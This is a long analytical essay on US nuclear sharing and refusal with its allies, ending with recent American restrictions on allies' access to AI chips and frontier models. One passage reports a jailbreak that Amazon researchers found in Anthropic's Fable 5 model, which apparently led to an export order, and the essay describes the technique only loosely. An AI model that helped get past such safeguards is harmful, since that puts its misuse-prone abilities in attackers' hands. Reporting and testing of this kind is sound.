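The chimney filters, the one safety feature that worked well, may owe something to American contact. In 1947 Terence Price, a young scientist at Harwell, worried that a fire would send radioactive dust up the chimneys, but the chairman of the design committee told him that nobody could filter so much air. Cockcroft then visited the United States and came back convinced that the chimneys needed filters. Construction was so far along that builders had to put the filters on top, and engineers mocked them as "Cockcroft's follies". The American Nuclear Society credits the filters with preventing a disaster. They caught about 95 percent of the radioactive dust but did not stop the iodine.

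By 1957 the British had run the piles for seven years, and the worst failings that October were their own. The core had too few thermometers, and some were in the wrong places to detect its hottest parts. David Mosey, who studied several reactor accidents, found that the only written instructions for the man in charge of the release were a memo of less than a hundred words. Ministers also wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international test ban could stop them, so managers altered the fuel to increase output and ran the pile hotter than its designers had intended. Technical staff objected, but their superiors overruled them.

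Penney led the official inquiry, although he was also the customer for Windscale's plutonium. His committee concluded that the operators had applied the second heating too soon and too quickly, but it could not rule out that the fire began in a cartridge making material for the hydrogen bomb. Lorna Arnold, the official historian who later secured the release of the papers, thought the exact cause was still unclear. She considered the accident "inevitable" by the time it happened and defended the operators, whom the government had publicly blamed.

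The McMahon Act therefore did not cause the fire, though it made air cooling more likely and meant the British learned about graphite more slowly. Haste and a tight budget were more to blame. The American refusal may have added to the haste, because British leaders hoped a hydrogen bomb would win back American cooperation. But they also wanted the bomb to keep Britain a world power, which would have been reason enough to hurry.

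Prime Minister Macmillan kept Penney's report secret because he feared its findings would damage both public confidence and the agreement he was negotiating with Washington to regain American nuclear help. He withheld it even from Hinton, who had built the piles and now headed the electricity industry. On 8 November 1957, the day Britain exploded its first successful hydrogen bomb, the government published a milder account. The full text became public only in January 1988, according to *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* (2017), which reprints the original.

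### The computer that France could not buy

Designing hydrogen bombs takes an enormous amount of calculation. In 1964 the American company Control Data introduced the 6600, then the fastest computer in the world, and the French weapons program wanted one. *Séminaire supercalculateurs* (2013), a slide deck on the history of supercomputers from Inria, France's national computing institute, dates the American refusal of an export license to May 1965. The refusal followed a presidential directive of April 1964 against sales of equipment that would directly help build a strategic nuclear force outside NATO's control.

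In 1966 de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul, a program to build a French computer industry. Many accounts present it as France's reply to the embargo, but the French also resented the 1964 sale of half of Bull, their leading computer maker, to the American company General Electric. That sale would have worried the government even if the CEA had received its machine.

After failing to buy a supercomputer for its weapons laboratory, France used the plan to subsidize a new company, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII), and to set up a research institute that later became Inria. The plan did not produce a rival to the 6600. According to Inria, the plan's main goal was a range of medium-sized business machines, and ideas for a large computer, the P4, remained very vague. CII mostly made machines other than supercomputers, and its first important model was an American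 design that it built under license.

The government had hoped to create a normal industry that could sell to private customers. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study based on the program's archives, argues that the state instead became the industry's funder, entrepreneur and client, much as in a state arsenal. Private buyers could still choose American computers because the embargo had applied only to weapons work. By 1969 France had 148 large computers, more than any other country except the United States. Seven came from the same Control Data series as the machine that Washington had refused to the CEA. In the mid-1970s, after an attempted European partnership failed, the government merged CII with a partly American-owned successor to Bull.

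France exploded its hydrogen bomb three years after the refusal. It might have done so sooner with a 6600, but there is no good way to tell how much sooner. Control Data later asked to sell the CEA a newer computer for weapons research. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* (1976), Kissinger doubted that such restrictions still did much good. He thought refusing the sale might slow French work somewhat, or force the French to make do with several weaker American machines they already owned, but would "still not prevent them from further developing their nuclear forces". He recommended making an exception for the sale.

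### Help for Israel and talks with Italy and West Germany

By February 1946, American intelligence had heard a rumor, from a supposedly reliable source according to Richelson, that some French scientists were willing to sell atomic know-how to "one of the smaller nations". Nothing seems to have come of it, but ten years later the French government itself began helping another country on a much larger scale.

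In 1957 France secretly agreed to help Israel build a reactor near Dimona in the Negev desert. French companies also built an underground plant there to extract plutonium. France and Israel had just fought Egypt together at Suez, and the French government saw Nasser as a common enemy because he supported the rebels in Algeria. De Gaulle tried to end French involvement in 1960, but a compromise allowed the companies to finish their work. Most historians think Israel could assemble a nuclear weapon by the June 1967 war.

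American refusal made it easier for France to help Israel's nuclear program. France had never signed anything like the Quebec Agreement, which had restricted what Britain could share with third parties. A French government that depended on American designs or fuel would have risked losing them. But French motives came from Suez and Algeria, and it is far from certain that an agreement with Washington would have outweighed them. Britain had such an agreement, yet in 1959 it sold surplus heavy water to a Norwegian company that supplied it to Israel for the Dimona reactor.

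France also looked for partners in Europe. In November 1957 the French, West German and Italian defense ministers signed a secret protocol on joint weapons research that included nuclear work. The following April they agreed to share the cost of the enrichment plant that France later built at Pierrelatte, with France and West Germany each paying 45 percent and Italy the rest. West Germany's promise not to make nuclear weapons covered only its own soil, so a plant in France would not obviously have broken it. De Gaulle canceled the arrangement within weeks of returning to power in June 1958, because he wanted a French bomb under French control. His desire for independence, which made him difficult for the Americans, thus also kept nuclear weapons from spreading further.

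France's freedom to export still worried Washington in 1976. When Kissinger recommended selling the CEA its computer, he hoped France would help tighten international guidelines on nuclear exports in return. He was particularly concerned about plants for extracting plutonium, like the one French companies had built at Dimona.

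## Whether sharing restrains an ally

The United States had been trading help for influence with Britain since 1958, long before Kissinger suggested the computer sale to France. If refusal pushed allies toward independent programs, sharing should have drawn them back. Britain is the best test of this because for twelve years Washington withheld most of what the British wanted, and then shared more with them than with any other country.

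### Why the offer came in 1958

The rules had already loosened a little. The two governments signed a limited agreement on atomic information in June 1955. The following summer, according to Brown, the US Air Force decided to share some of its targeting plans with the Royal Air Force, whose new bombers were coming into service. The Suez crisis interrupted the talks, but they resumed early in 1957 under Macmillan, the new prime minister and a wartime friend of Eisenhower's.

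On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. A rocket that could do this could probably also carry a bomb to an American city. Macmillan saw an opening and wrote to Eisenhower, "What are we going to do about these Russians?", suggesting that the two countries pool their efforts. Lewis Strauss, who advised Eisenhower on atomic matters and had always been less willing to share, happened to be passing through London, so the British briefed him. Within three weeks of the launch Macmillan was in Washington, seeking the full exchange of nuclear technology, which he called "the great prize". On 25 October Eisenhower publicly promised closer collaboration, which would require Congress to change the law.

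Sputnik explains this promise better than the British hydrogen bomb does. Britain exploded its first true hydrogen bomb on 8 November, two weeks after Eisenhower spoke. Its tests that spring had fallen well short, although the British government presented them as a success and some Americans may have believed it. The hydrogen bomb probably mattered more the next year, when Congress limited the fullest exchange to allies that had made "substantial progress" and American officials had to decide how much to show Britain. By then Britain had exploded two hydrogen bombs, and American designers could expect to learn something in return.

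### What the agreement gave

The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. Its text, in the UK Government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958), let them exchange classified information for planning, training, assessing enemies, and designing military reactors and the missiles and aircraft that would carry atomic weapons. In 1946, an American who gave Britain information on weapon design would have risked prison, but a separate paragraph of the agreement let either government pass on further information if it judged this necessary to improve the other's "atomic weapon design, development and fabrication capability".

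The United States also agreed to let Britain buy one complete nuclear engine for a submarine, with enough enriched uranium to run it for ten years. De Gaulle thought that Dulles, two days later, had promised France something similar. On 7 May 1959, the day France got permission to buy fuel for a reactor on land, Britain signed a second, much more generous deal. According to Hansard (1959), Macmillan told Parliament that Britain could now buy parts of atomic weapons "other than the actual warheads", and that nuclear materials could move in both directions. The UK Government's *Amendment to the Agreement for Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy* (1959) shows that these materials included some for use in British weapons. Britain later sent plutonium to the United States and received highly enriched uranium, so it no longer had to make every ingredient itself.

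Neither country could give the other a complete atomic weapon, and each could use what it received only for defense plans in their mutual interest. Neither could pass what it received to a third country without its partner's consent, which closed off what might have been France's best source of help with a hydrogen bomb.

The agreement had no end date, but after ten years either side could stop exchanging information by giving a year's notice, and the permission to transfer materials and parts ran only to the end of 1969. The two governments kept renewing that permission until 2024, when, according to *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024), they moved to make the arrangement indefinite. IPFM's *US-UK Mutual Defense Agreement (2024)* (2024) has the current text, with amendments up to July 2024.

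The historian John Baylis has called the 1958 US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement "one of the most remarkable agreements ever reached between two sovereign states". Britain had spent more than three years learning to design hydrogen bombs, but it gave up its own designs almost as soon as the agreement let it copy a better one. Wikipedia's *1958 US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* describes how the British adapted an American warhead, the W28, for their Blue Steel missile and named their version Red Snow.

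### Skybolt and Nassau

Blue Steel was a weapon that a bomber had to carry most of the way to its target. For the longer term, Britain had been developing a ballistic missile called Blue Streak, but it took too long to fuel and its launch sites could not move, so a surprise attack might have destroyed it on the ground. In March 1960 Eisenhower told Macmillan that Britain could buy Skybolt, an American ballistic missile that a bomber would launch from about a thousand miles away. Macmillan's government canceled Blue Streak the next month. It also let American submarines use a base at Holy Loch in Scotland, although the two governments kept the deals formally separate.

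Britain gave up a large part of its independent program because it could buy a finished product, which looks like the restraint that supporters of sharing would hope for. But the chiefs of staff had already turned against Blue Streak, so the American offer mainly made it easier to cancel.

It also left the future of the British force dependent on an American weapon that didn't work yet. Skybolt failed its early tests, and by late 1962 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, had concluded that other American missiles could do the same job for less money. In a speech that June he had also called small national nuclear forces dangerous, expensive and unconvincing. When he confirmed in London on 11 December that he meant to cancel Skybolt, many there suspected a plot to push Britain out of the nuclear business. Some American officials would have welcomed that. Richard Neustadt, a political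 scientist whom Kennedy asked to investigate afterwards, mostly blamed misunderstanding, with each government waiting for the other to propose a substitute.

Kennedy and Macmillan met at Nassau in the Bahamas a week later. Kennedy offered to split the cost of finishing Skybolt, or to sell Britain an older missile called Hound Dog. Macmillan turned down both and asked for Polaris, a missile fired from submerged submarines and much better than anything Britain had expected to own. He warned that if the talks failed, his government could fall and British opinion could turn against the alliance.

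Kennedy gave way and agreed to sell Britain the missiles, while Britain would build the submarines and the warheads. Britain would assign the force to NATO except when its government decided that "supreme national interests are at stake". That exception let Macmillan tell voters that the force was independent while Kennedy told the other allies that it belonged to NATO. A Skybolt test finally succeeded the day after the meeting ended. The first British Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1968.

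### Who gained influence over whom

On one reading, sharing gave Washington influence over a British force that it could not abolish. Holmes argues that the 1958 agreement created a lopsided relationship and completely ended Britain's pursuit of an independent deterrent. That is a bit overstated, because Britain still made its own warheads and a British prime minister could still order their use. But Britain never again developed its own long-range missile, and after Polaris it bought another American one, Trident.

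The Skybolt affair is the best evidence that sharing restrains an ally. When the Americans cancelled the missile, Macmillan flew to Nassau and asked for a different American one. If refusal always drove allies to independence, Britain would have revived Blue Streak or something like it. Four years of sharing had changed how Britain responded when the Americans let it down.

Yet the same affair shows how hard it was for Washington to use its influence. Kennedy had a chance to end the British force, or at least let it decline as Soviet air defenses improved, and several of his advisers wanted him to take it. Instead he sold Britain a better weapon on easy terms, because the alternative was a public quarrel with his closest ally.

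The other reading is that the United States shared with Britain because Britain had built its own program. Britain met the "substantial progress" condition because it had spent more than a decade building bombs without much American help. Polaris fits this reading too, since the missiles came without warheads and were useful only to a country that could make its own. Attlee's ministers had not planned any of this when they decided to build a bomb in 1947, but the decision served Britain very well.

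This reading has a weakness too, since the Americans came close to offering Britain a partnership in the 1949 talks, three years before its first test. A tested bomb was therefore not strictly necessary, though it may have become so after Fuchs's spying was exposed, when Congress needed a reason to trust the British again and an argument that there was little left to hide from them.

The two readings are compatible. Building a bomb made Britain eligible for American help, and the help then made Britain dependent. Sharing clearly did not reduce the number of countries with nuclear weapons or make British weapons less dangerous. Britain also continued some weapons work on its own, secretly spending about £1 billion in the 1970s on Chevaline, a system for getting its Polaris warheads past the defenses around Moscow.

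### Secret advice for France

France got American help later, on a smaller scale and in secret. In 1989 the Princeton professor Richard Ullman reported in *Foreign Policy* that the United States had been assisting the French nuclear force since the early 1970s. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, the White House confirmed the cooperation but rejected Ullman's view that it had almost certainly broken American law. Officials traced the cooperation to a 1961 agreement on training and military planning, which the two countries suspended in 1966 and resumed in 1972.

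Documents published since then put the start slightly earlier. History News Network's *U.S. Assistance for French Nuclear Forces Earlier Than Previously Reported* (2011) dates it to 1970–71. The US State Department's *France, 1973–1976* summarizes Nixon's order to continue limited help to the French missile program while officials reviewed the policy. *Memorandum from John B. Walsh to the Secretary of Defense* (1974) reports that by December 1974 there were also talks on nuclear safety and ideas for doing more.

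The most delicate help concerned warheads, because the law did not allow Americans to give France their designs. The two sides got around this through "negative guidance", in which French scientists described what they were considering and the Americans indicated when they were on the wrong track. History News Network compares it to a game of twenty questions. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers can in principle pick out one possibility from about a million, though engineering choices don't divide up so neatly. French scientists had lost years to wrong approaches in the 1960s, so they valued being warned of dead ends.

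According to the French analyst Bruno Tertrais in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, Nixon reasoned that he could not stop the French program and might as well take part in it. He thought helping would strengthen the West against the Soviet Union, let the Americans learn more about French weapons and keep France in the western camp. Tertrais thinks helping was wise, and notes that France stayed more independent than Britain in technology, industry and operations. As far as anyone knows, the Americans never gave France a warhead design or anything else it could not have developed alone.

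In France, as in Britain, American help came after the country had built a bomb. It improved relations and probably saved the French some money, but it did not lead them to give up any major part of their program. By 1970 they had paid for the expensive plants and missiles that an earlier offer might have made unnecessary. The two cases are weak evidence about whether sharing could have prevented a bomb, because help came so late in both.

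### Helping others to produce

Several countries got nuclear help before they had a bomb. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He counted a country as receiving "sensitive" assistance if another state helped it design or build a weapon, gave it a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helped it build a plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. He did not count ordinary reactors, training, bombers or missiles.

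Kroenig used a hazard model, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor multiplies a country's risk of acquiring the bomb at any given time. In his main model, sensitive assistance multiplied that risk by about 8.1 (e raised to the coefficient, 2.093), an increase of 711 percent. Among the 18 countries that already had weapons programs, it raised the risk by 338 percent. When he compared recipients only with similar countries that got no help, the estimated increase was more than 1,200 percent.

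These numbers are much less certain than they look. Only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig reports in a footnote that dropping any two of the three makes the result statistically insignificant. His main model also has nine explanatory variables for at most nine acquisitions, while a common rule of thumb is to have about ten events per variable. Even if the model is sound, its margin of error runs from roughly a doubling of the risk to a 28-fold increase.

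Some of the apparent effect of nuclear help may also come from the recipient's desire for a bomb. Israel, for example, asked France for a reactor and a plutonium plant because it was interested in a bomb. Kroenig's comparison of similar countries accounts for wealth, industry, rivals and alliances, but no variable can measure how badly a government wants a weapon. The smaller figure for countries that already had weapons programs suggests that this desire matters.

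Still, the basic claim is hard to doubt. A country that receives a plant for making fissile material has much less left to do, as Israel's rapid progress with French help suggests.

In Kroenig's data, a country's own industry mattered far more than foreign help. Having a certain level of steel production and electricity raised the risk of proliferation by almost 3,000 percent. Britain and France both had plenty of industry, so withholding production technology was bound to work less well on them than on a poorer country. The data also list France as a supplier to five of the twelve recipients (Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan and Egypt), more than any other supplier. Four of those cases began between 1971 and 1980, while the Americans were secretly helping France. Sharing evidently did not give the United States quick control over French exports, although France did drop its plan for a Pakistani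 plutonium plant in 1978 under American pressure.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation and found that countries receiving civilian help were also more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to get them, especially if they faced a military threat. He included training and research reactors in this finding, and concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof". Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) collected published replies to his article in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. In Kroenig's own earlier data, by contrast, countries that received help with a reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire a bomb.

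Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, also disagrees with Fuhrmann. He counted power reactors instead of agreements, and found 28 countries that had built, started building or inherited them and never pursued a weapon. Only five countries began an energy program before a weapons program, and of those only Argentina already had a power reactor running when its weapons program began. In his statistical analysis, countries with energy programs were not significantly more likely to seek the bomb, or to get it once they had tried. The analysis could easily have missed a real effect, though, because these events are as rare in Miller's data as in Kroenig's.

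Miller's explanation is more useful here than his statistics. Most power reactors need enriched fuel, which few countries make. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programs, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A government that buys fuel abroad has a lot to lose if its suppliers catch it building a bomb. From the 1950s American officials deliberately encouraged this dependence. They were willing to sell finished fuel, but in the 1970s they worked to block or restrict sales of enrichment and plutonium plants to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan.

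This only works while production remains difficult. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Scott Kemp studied how twenty countries developed gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium. He concluded that almost any state could now build a basic 1960s design without foreign help or materials that exporters could control. Miller notes in summarizing this work that most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so without being caught. Iraq failed at one enrichment method after another in the 1980s, which is a reason for caution about Kemp's conclusion. But if he is even roughly right, export controls can do little more than delay new bombs, and governments that want to prevent them have to address the reasons countries want them.

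### Protection, and the threat to remove it

Kroenig's data offer some support for the idea that protection weakens a country's reasons to build a bomb. In his main model, a defense pact with a nuclear power cut the risk of acquiring a bomb by about 83 percent. But the result is only weakly significant, and it disappears among countries that already had weapons programs. Countries with little interest in a bomb may also find it easier to get a pact.

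Francis Gavin, in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), argues that protection was one of many tools American presidents used to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to friends as well as enemies. Over seven decades of American policy, he finds persistent efforts that also included treaties, sanctions, export controls and even threats of force. This is a historical interpretation, so it has no sample or estimate to check, and it is hard to prove wrong because the strategy he describes can include both helping and refusing an ally. But it is a good reason not to credit an ally's restraint to a guarantee alone, since Washington was usually applying pressure at the same time.

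West Germany depended on American troops for its defense, and many scholars thought this protection meant it didn't need a bomb. Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) uses historical records of German decisions to argue against that view. Gerzhoy found that German leaders persistently doubted the Americans would stay and fight, and wanted a nuclear force of their own. They gave up the idea because American officials threatened to abandon them if they pursued it.

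According to Gerzhoy, such threats work only if the ally depends heavily on its protector and believes that the protection will continue if it complies. An ally that expects its protector to leave anyway has no reason to give up a bomb.

His study covers only one country, and an unusual one. West Germany was the weaker party in a divided nation on the front line of the Cold War, with Soviet troops across the border. But the case exposes a flaw in the statistics. In the coding that Miller uses, West Germany neither pursued nuclear weapons nor seriously considered them. The secret protocols it signed with France and Italy in 1957 and 1958 suggest otherwise. If other countries also wanted a bomb and backed down under private pressure, researchers will have missed them and underestimated what threats and guarantees can do.

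### Production and control

Much of the disagreement about sharing comes from using one word for different things. Giving an ally the means to produce weapons adds to what it can build, whatever happens to its motives. Giving it protection, or finished products that the supplier still controls, leaves it no more able to build a bomb and may leave it with less reason to. The three allies got very different mixtures:

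| | Means of production | Protection or finished products | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain after 1958 | Weapon designs, nuclear material, a submarine reactor | NATO membership; missiles that Britain could fire on its own | Kept and improved its bombs; stopped developing long-range missiles |
| France before 1970 | Very little | NATO membership; an offer of weapons under American or NATO control | Built its own bombs, aircraft and missiles |
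| West Germany | None for weapons | NATO membership; American troops; American warheads for German forces, under American guard | Gave up the option of a bomb |

The United States supplied Britain with both know-how and finished products. American designs and material improved the warheads that Britain continued to produce, but Britain stopped developing its own missiles because it could get them from the United States.

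Polaris also shows that supplying a finished product does little to restrain an ally unless someone else can prevent its use. Britain could put its own warheads on the missiles and, in an emergency, fire them without asking permission. That was why Macmillan accepted them and why Kennedy's advisers had doubts about selling them.

France is the hardest case for the view that protection is enough to restrain an ally. It had the same NATO guarantee as West Germany, but de Gaulle still turned down American weapons that he could not use without permission. He was able to refuse because West Germany, with its American garrison, lay between France and the Soviet army. A threat to abandon France would have confirmed what he already believed about the Americans. An offer of production technology might have pleased him, but France would have built a bomb sooner.

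West Germany accepted American control because it had no good alternative. From the late 1950s German aircrews trained to carry American bombs that American soldiers guarded, and from 1967 German ministers had a regular seat in NATO's discussions of nuclear planning. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most of its members never to acquire nuclear weapons, in November 1969 and ratified it in 1975. But it did not give up nuclear technology, and in March 1970 it agreed with Britain and the Netherlands to enrich uranium together in centrifuges for use in power stations.

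## What the United States has withheld from allies in AI

The difference between giving an ally the means of production and giving it a finished product applies to AI as well. Developers train a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, on many thousands of specialized chips, most of them from the American company Nvidia. Training produces a set of numbers called weights, which encode what the model has learned. American developers rarely hand over the weights of their best models. Instead, customers send requests over the internet to computers that the developer controls, and the developer can cut off their access at any time.

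Since January 2025 Washington has restricted some allies' access to the chips and, for shorter periods, to the models.

### Three tiers of chip buyers

The Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule, in its last week in office. It was an export control, a rule that requires government permission before a technology goes to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, could keep buying advanced chips freely. China and other adversaries remained almost completely shut out. Every other country faced a cap, which the White House (2025) put at the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips.

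The capped middle tier included 17 of the 27 members of the European Union and 19 members of NATO, though Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) puts the NATO figure at almost two dozen. Poland had the same American promise of defense as Germany but was in a lower tier for chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that Poland and the Baltic states would feel slighted, "and bitterly so".

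The main stated aim was to keep chips from China. American officials worried that Chinese organizations were renting computing power from data centers in other countries, or buying chips through shell companies. But the White House also wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", and the Biden administration had already used chips as leverage. Before G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, could buy Nvidia chips, it had to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and take Microsoft as a partner.

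Countries could import more chips than the caps alone allowed. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no license and did not count toward the cap. A government could double its cap by aligning its export controls and security with American policy, and a local company that met the security standards could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. The Carnegie Endowment expected the rule to matter mostly to the few countries that could build very large data centers. The rule also restricted the export of model weights, but only above a threshold that no existing model had reached, and it exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

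The caps never took effect. In May 2025, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

### The chip rule of November 2026

A narrower rule replaced it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. The Commerce Department again cited the risk of diversion to China. Thailand is a treaty ally of the United States, and Singapore is a close security partner that has asked for "trusted access" to the technology. The license requirement lets American officials approve or refuse each sale.

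The rule exempts buyers with headquarters in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into its data center in Singapore without a license, as long as the exporter reports the sale, but a Singaporean company needs a license. This makes sense if officials trust American companies more to keep chips away from China. It also makes it easier for Singaporeans to rent computing power than to own it. American policy on reactor fuel in the 1970s had a similar effect.

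Another part of the rule applies to every ally. A data center anywhere in the world needs a license for advanced chips if it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100 chips, which is small for a modern data center. Britain and Japan can still buy as many chips as they like, but the United States can restrict which foreign customers use them, much as the Quebec Agreement let it restrict what Britain told third parties.

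### Waiting for Mythos

On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In tests it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release, so it created a program called Project Glasswing, which offered the model to about 50 organizations, most of them American, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

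Only the American and British governments had access to the model at first, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Britain's AI Security Institute tested it in April. The Decoder reported that Germany's cybersecurity agency had learned how the model worked only through conversations with Anthropic.

Anthropic soon wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, but the White House objected. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve so many customers without slowing the government's own use of the model. The concern about computing power applied even to trustworthy users, so an ally could be denied access simply because capacity was short.

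By 2 June the objection had evidently eased. Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding around 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with partners including the American government. One of the countries was Australia, whose security agencies had waited eight weeks while Anthropic briefed them on the model without letting them use it. Anthropic had also invited the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described as the first EU body to get access.

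It is unclear how much of Australia's wait was due to American refusal. Anthropic had withheld the model from nearly everyone for its own reasons, and the White House then opposed a wider release for some weeks, but there is no sign that either singled out Australia. The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI* compares such models to fighter aircraft, noting that the United States sold Australia the F-35 but would not sell it the F-22.

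### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted Glasswing partners could use it.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. From then on, Anthropic needed a license to provide either version to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

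The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June said the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. Officials may also have feared that a group linked to China would use the jailbreak, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* warns that this claim rests on anonymous sources.

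Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, with safeguards that kept the public from using those abilities. When officials heard that the safeguards had failed, they could not know within a day how bad the failure was, and the model would have stayed available to attackers while officials investigated.

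Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). As the company understood it, the jailbreak consisted mainly of asking the model to read code and fix the flaws in it. This had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no developer could release anything if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so under a law with clear and fair procedures. Lutnick's letter had not explained the security concern in any detail.

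Anthropic's later tests support much of this. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon report included one case in which Fable 5 wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was judging its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders also signed a letter asking the government to drop the restrictions. If they were right, foreign attackers could get almost everything the order denied them elsewhere. Officials may still have acted reasonably on 12 June, when they had only the Amazon report to go on.

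A rule based on nationality was a poor fit for the danger, since an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The administration seems to have chosen export controls because it had no better legal tool. Even their legal basis was doubtful, as Rasser (2026) points out in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, because the software never leaves the United States when someone in London uses a model on an American server. On 23 June, an American customer of Anthropic sued over the order.

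The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore could not block only foreigners, and switched off both models for everyone. For the first two weeks, most Americans had no more access than anyone else. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations, while foreign ones had to wait.

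The American companies Cisco and Dragos kept access to the older Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, but ENISA learned that it would not be joining Glasswing after all.

### Britain asks for an exemption

Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to restore British access. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. One anonymous source is weak evidence for what the White House told Starmer, but Britain did not get an exemption, even though its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

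An exemption might not have helped much, because Anthropic could not tell British users from others. People familiar with the talks expected Trump to lift the restriction for everyone, and he did.

Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few British users can have come to depend on it, although The Next Web writes that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built it into their work and suddenly lost it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, which had been its best public model until that week. The order alarmed British ministers mainly because of what it meant for the future. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said it had direct implications for defense, since the armed forces now used the most capable models in drones and cybersecurity.

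### How the order ended

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Rasser says public access to Fable 5 returned that day, but Anthropic says users regained it on 1 July.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The company had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic promised American officials, but not allied governments, more early access to its most powerful future models for testing before release.

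### OpenAI's American preview

Washington handled the next powerful model more quietly. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), a source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. This was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release.

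OpenAI began a preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June with about 20 companies, all based in the United States. It objected that the process kept its best tools from people who needed them, including "global partners", but agreed to it as the quickest way to a wider release. eNCA's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) notes that these companies' employees abroad could also use the model. An engineer in an American partner's London office could therefore use it, while a British company could not. Under the June order on Anthropic's models, the same engineer's access would have depended on nationality.

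The general release followed on 9 July. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July, a White House official denied that the government had cleared the release, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". That was formally correct, since OpenAI had accepted a request. But the request came two weeks after the order against Anthropic, which had first declined to pause, so OpenAI had good reason to agree.

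### Materials and finished products

Nearly all these acts withheld either materials or finished products:

| American act | What some or all allies could not get | Kind of refusal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Chips above a national cap | Materials | About four months, never enforced |
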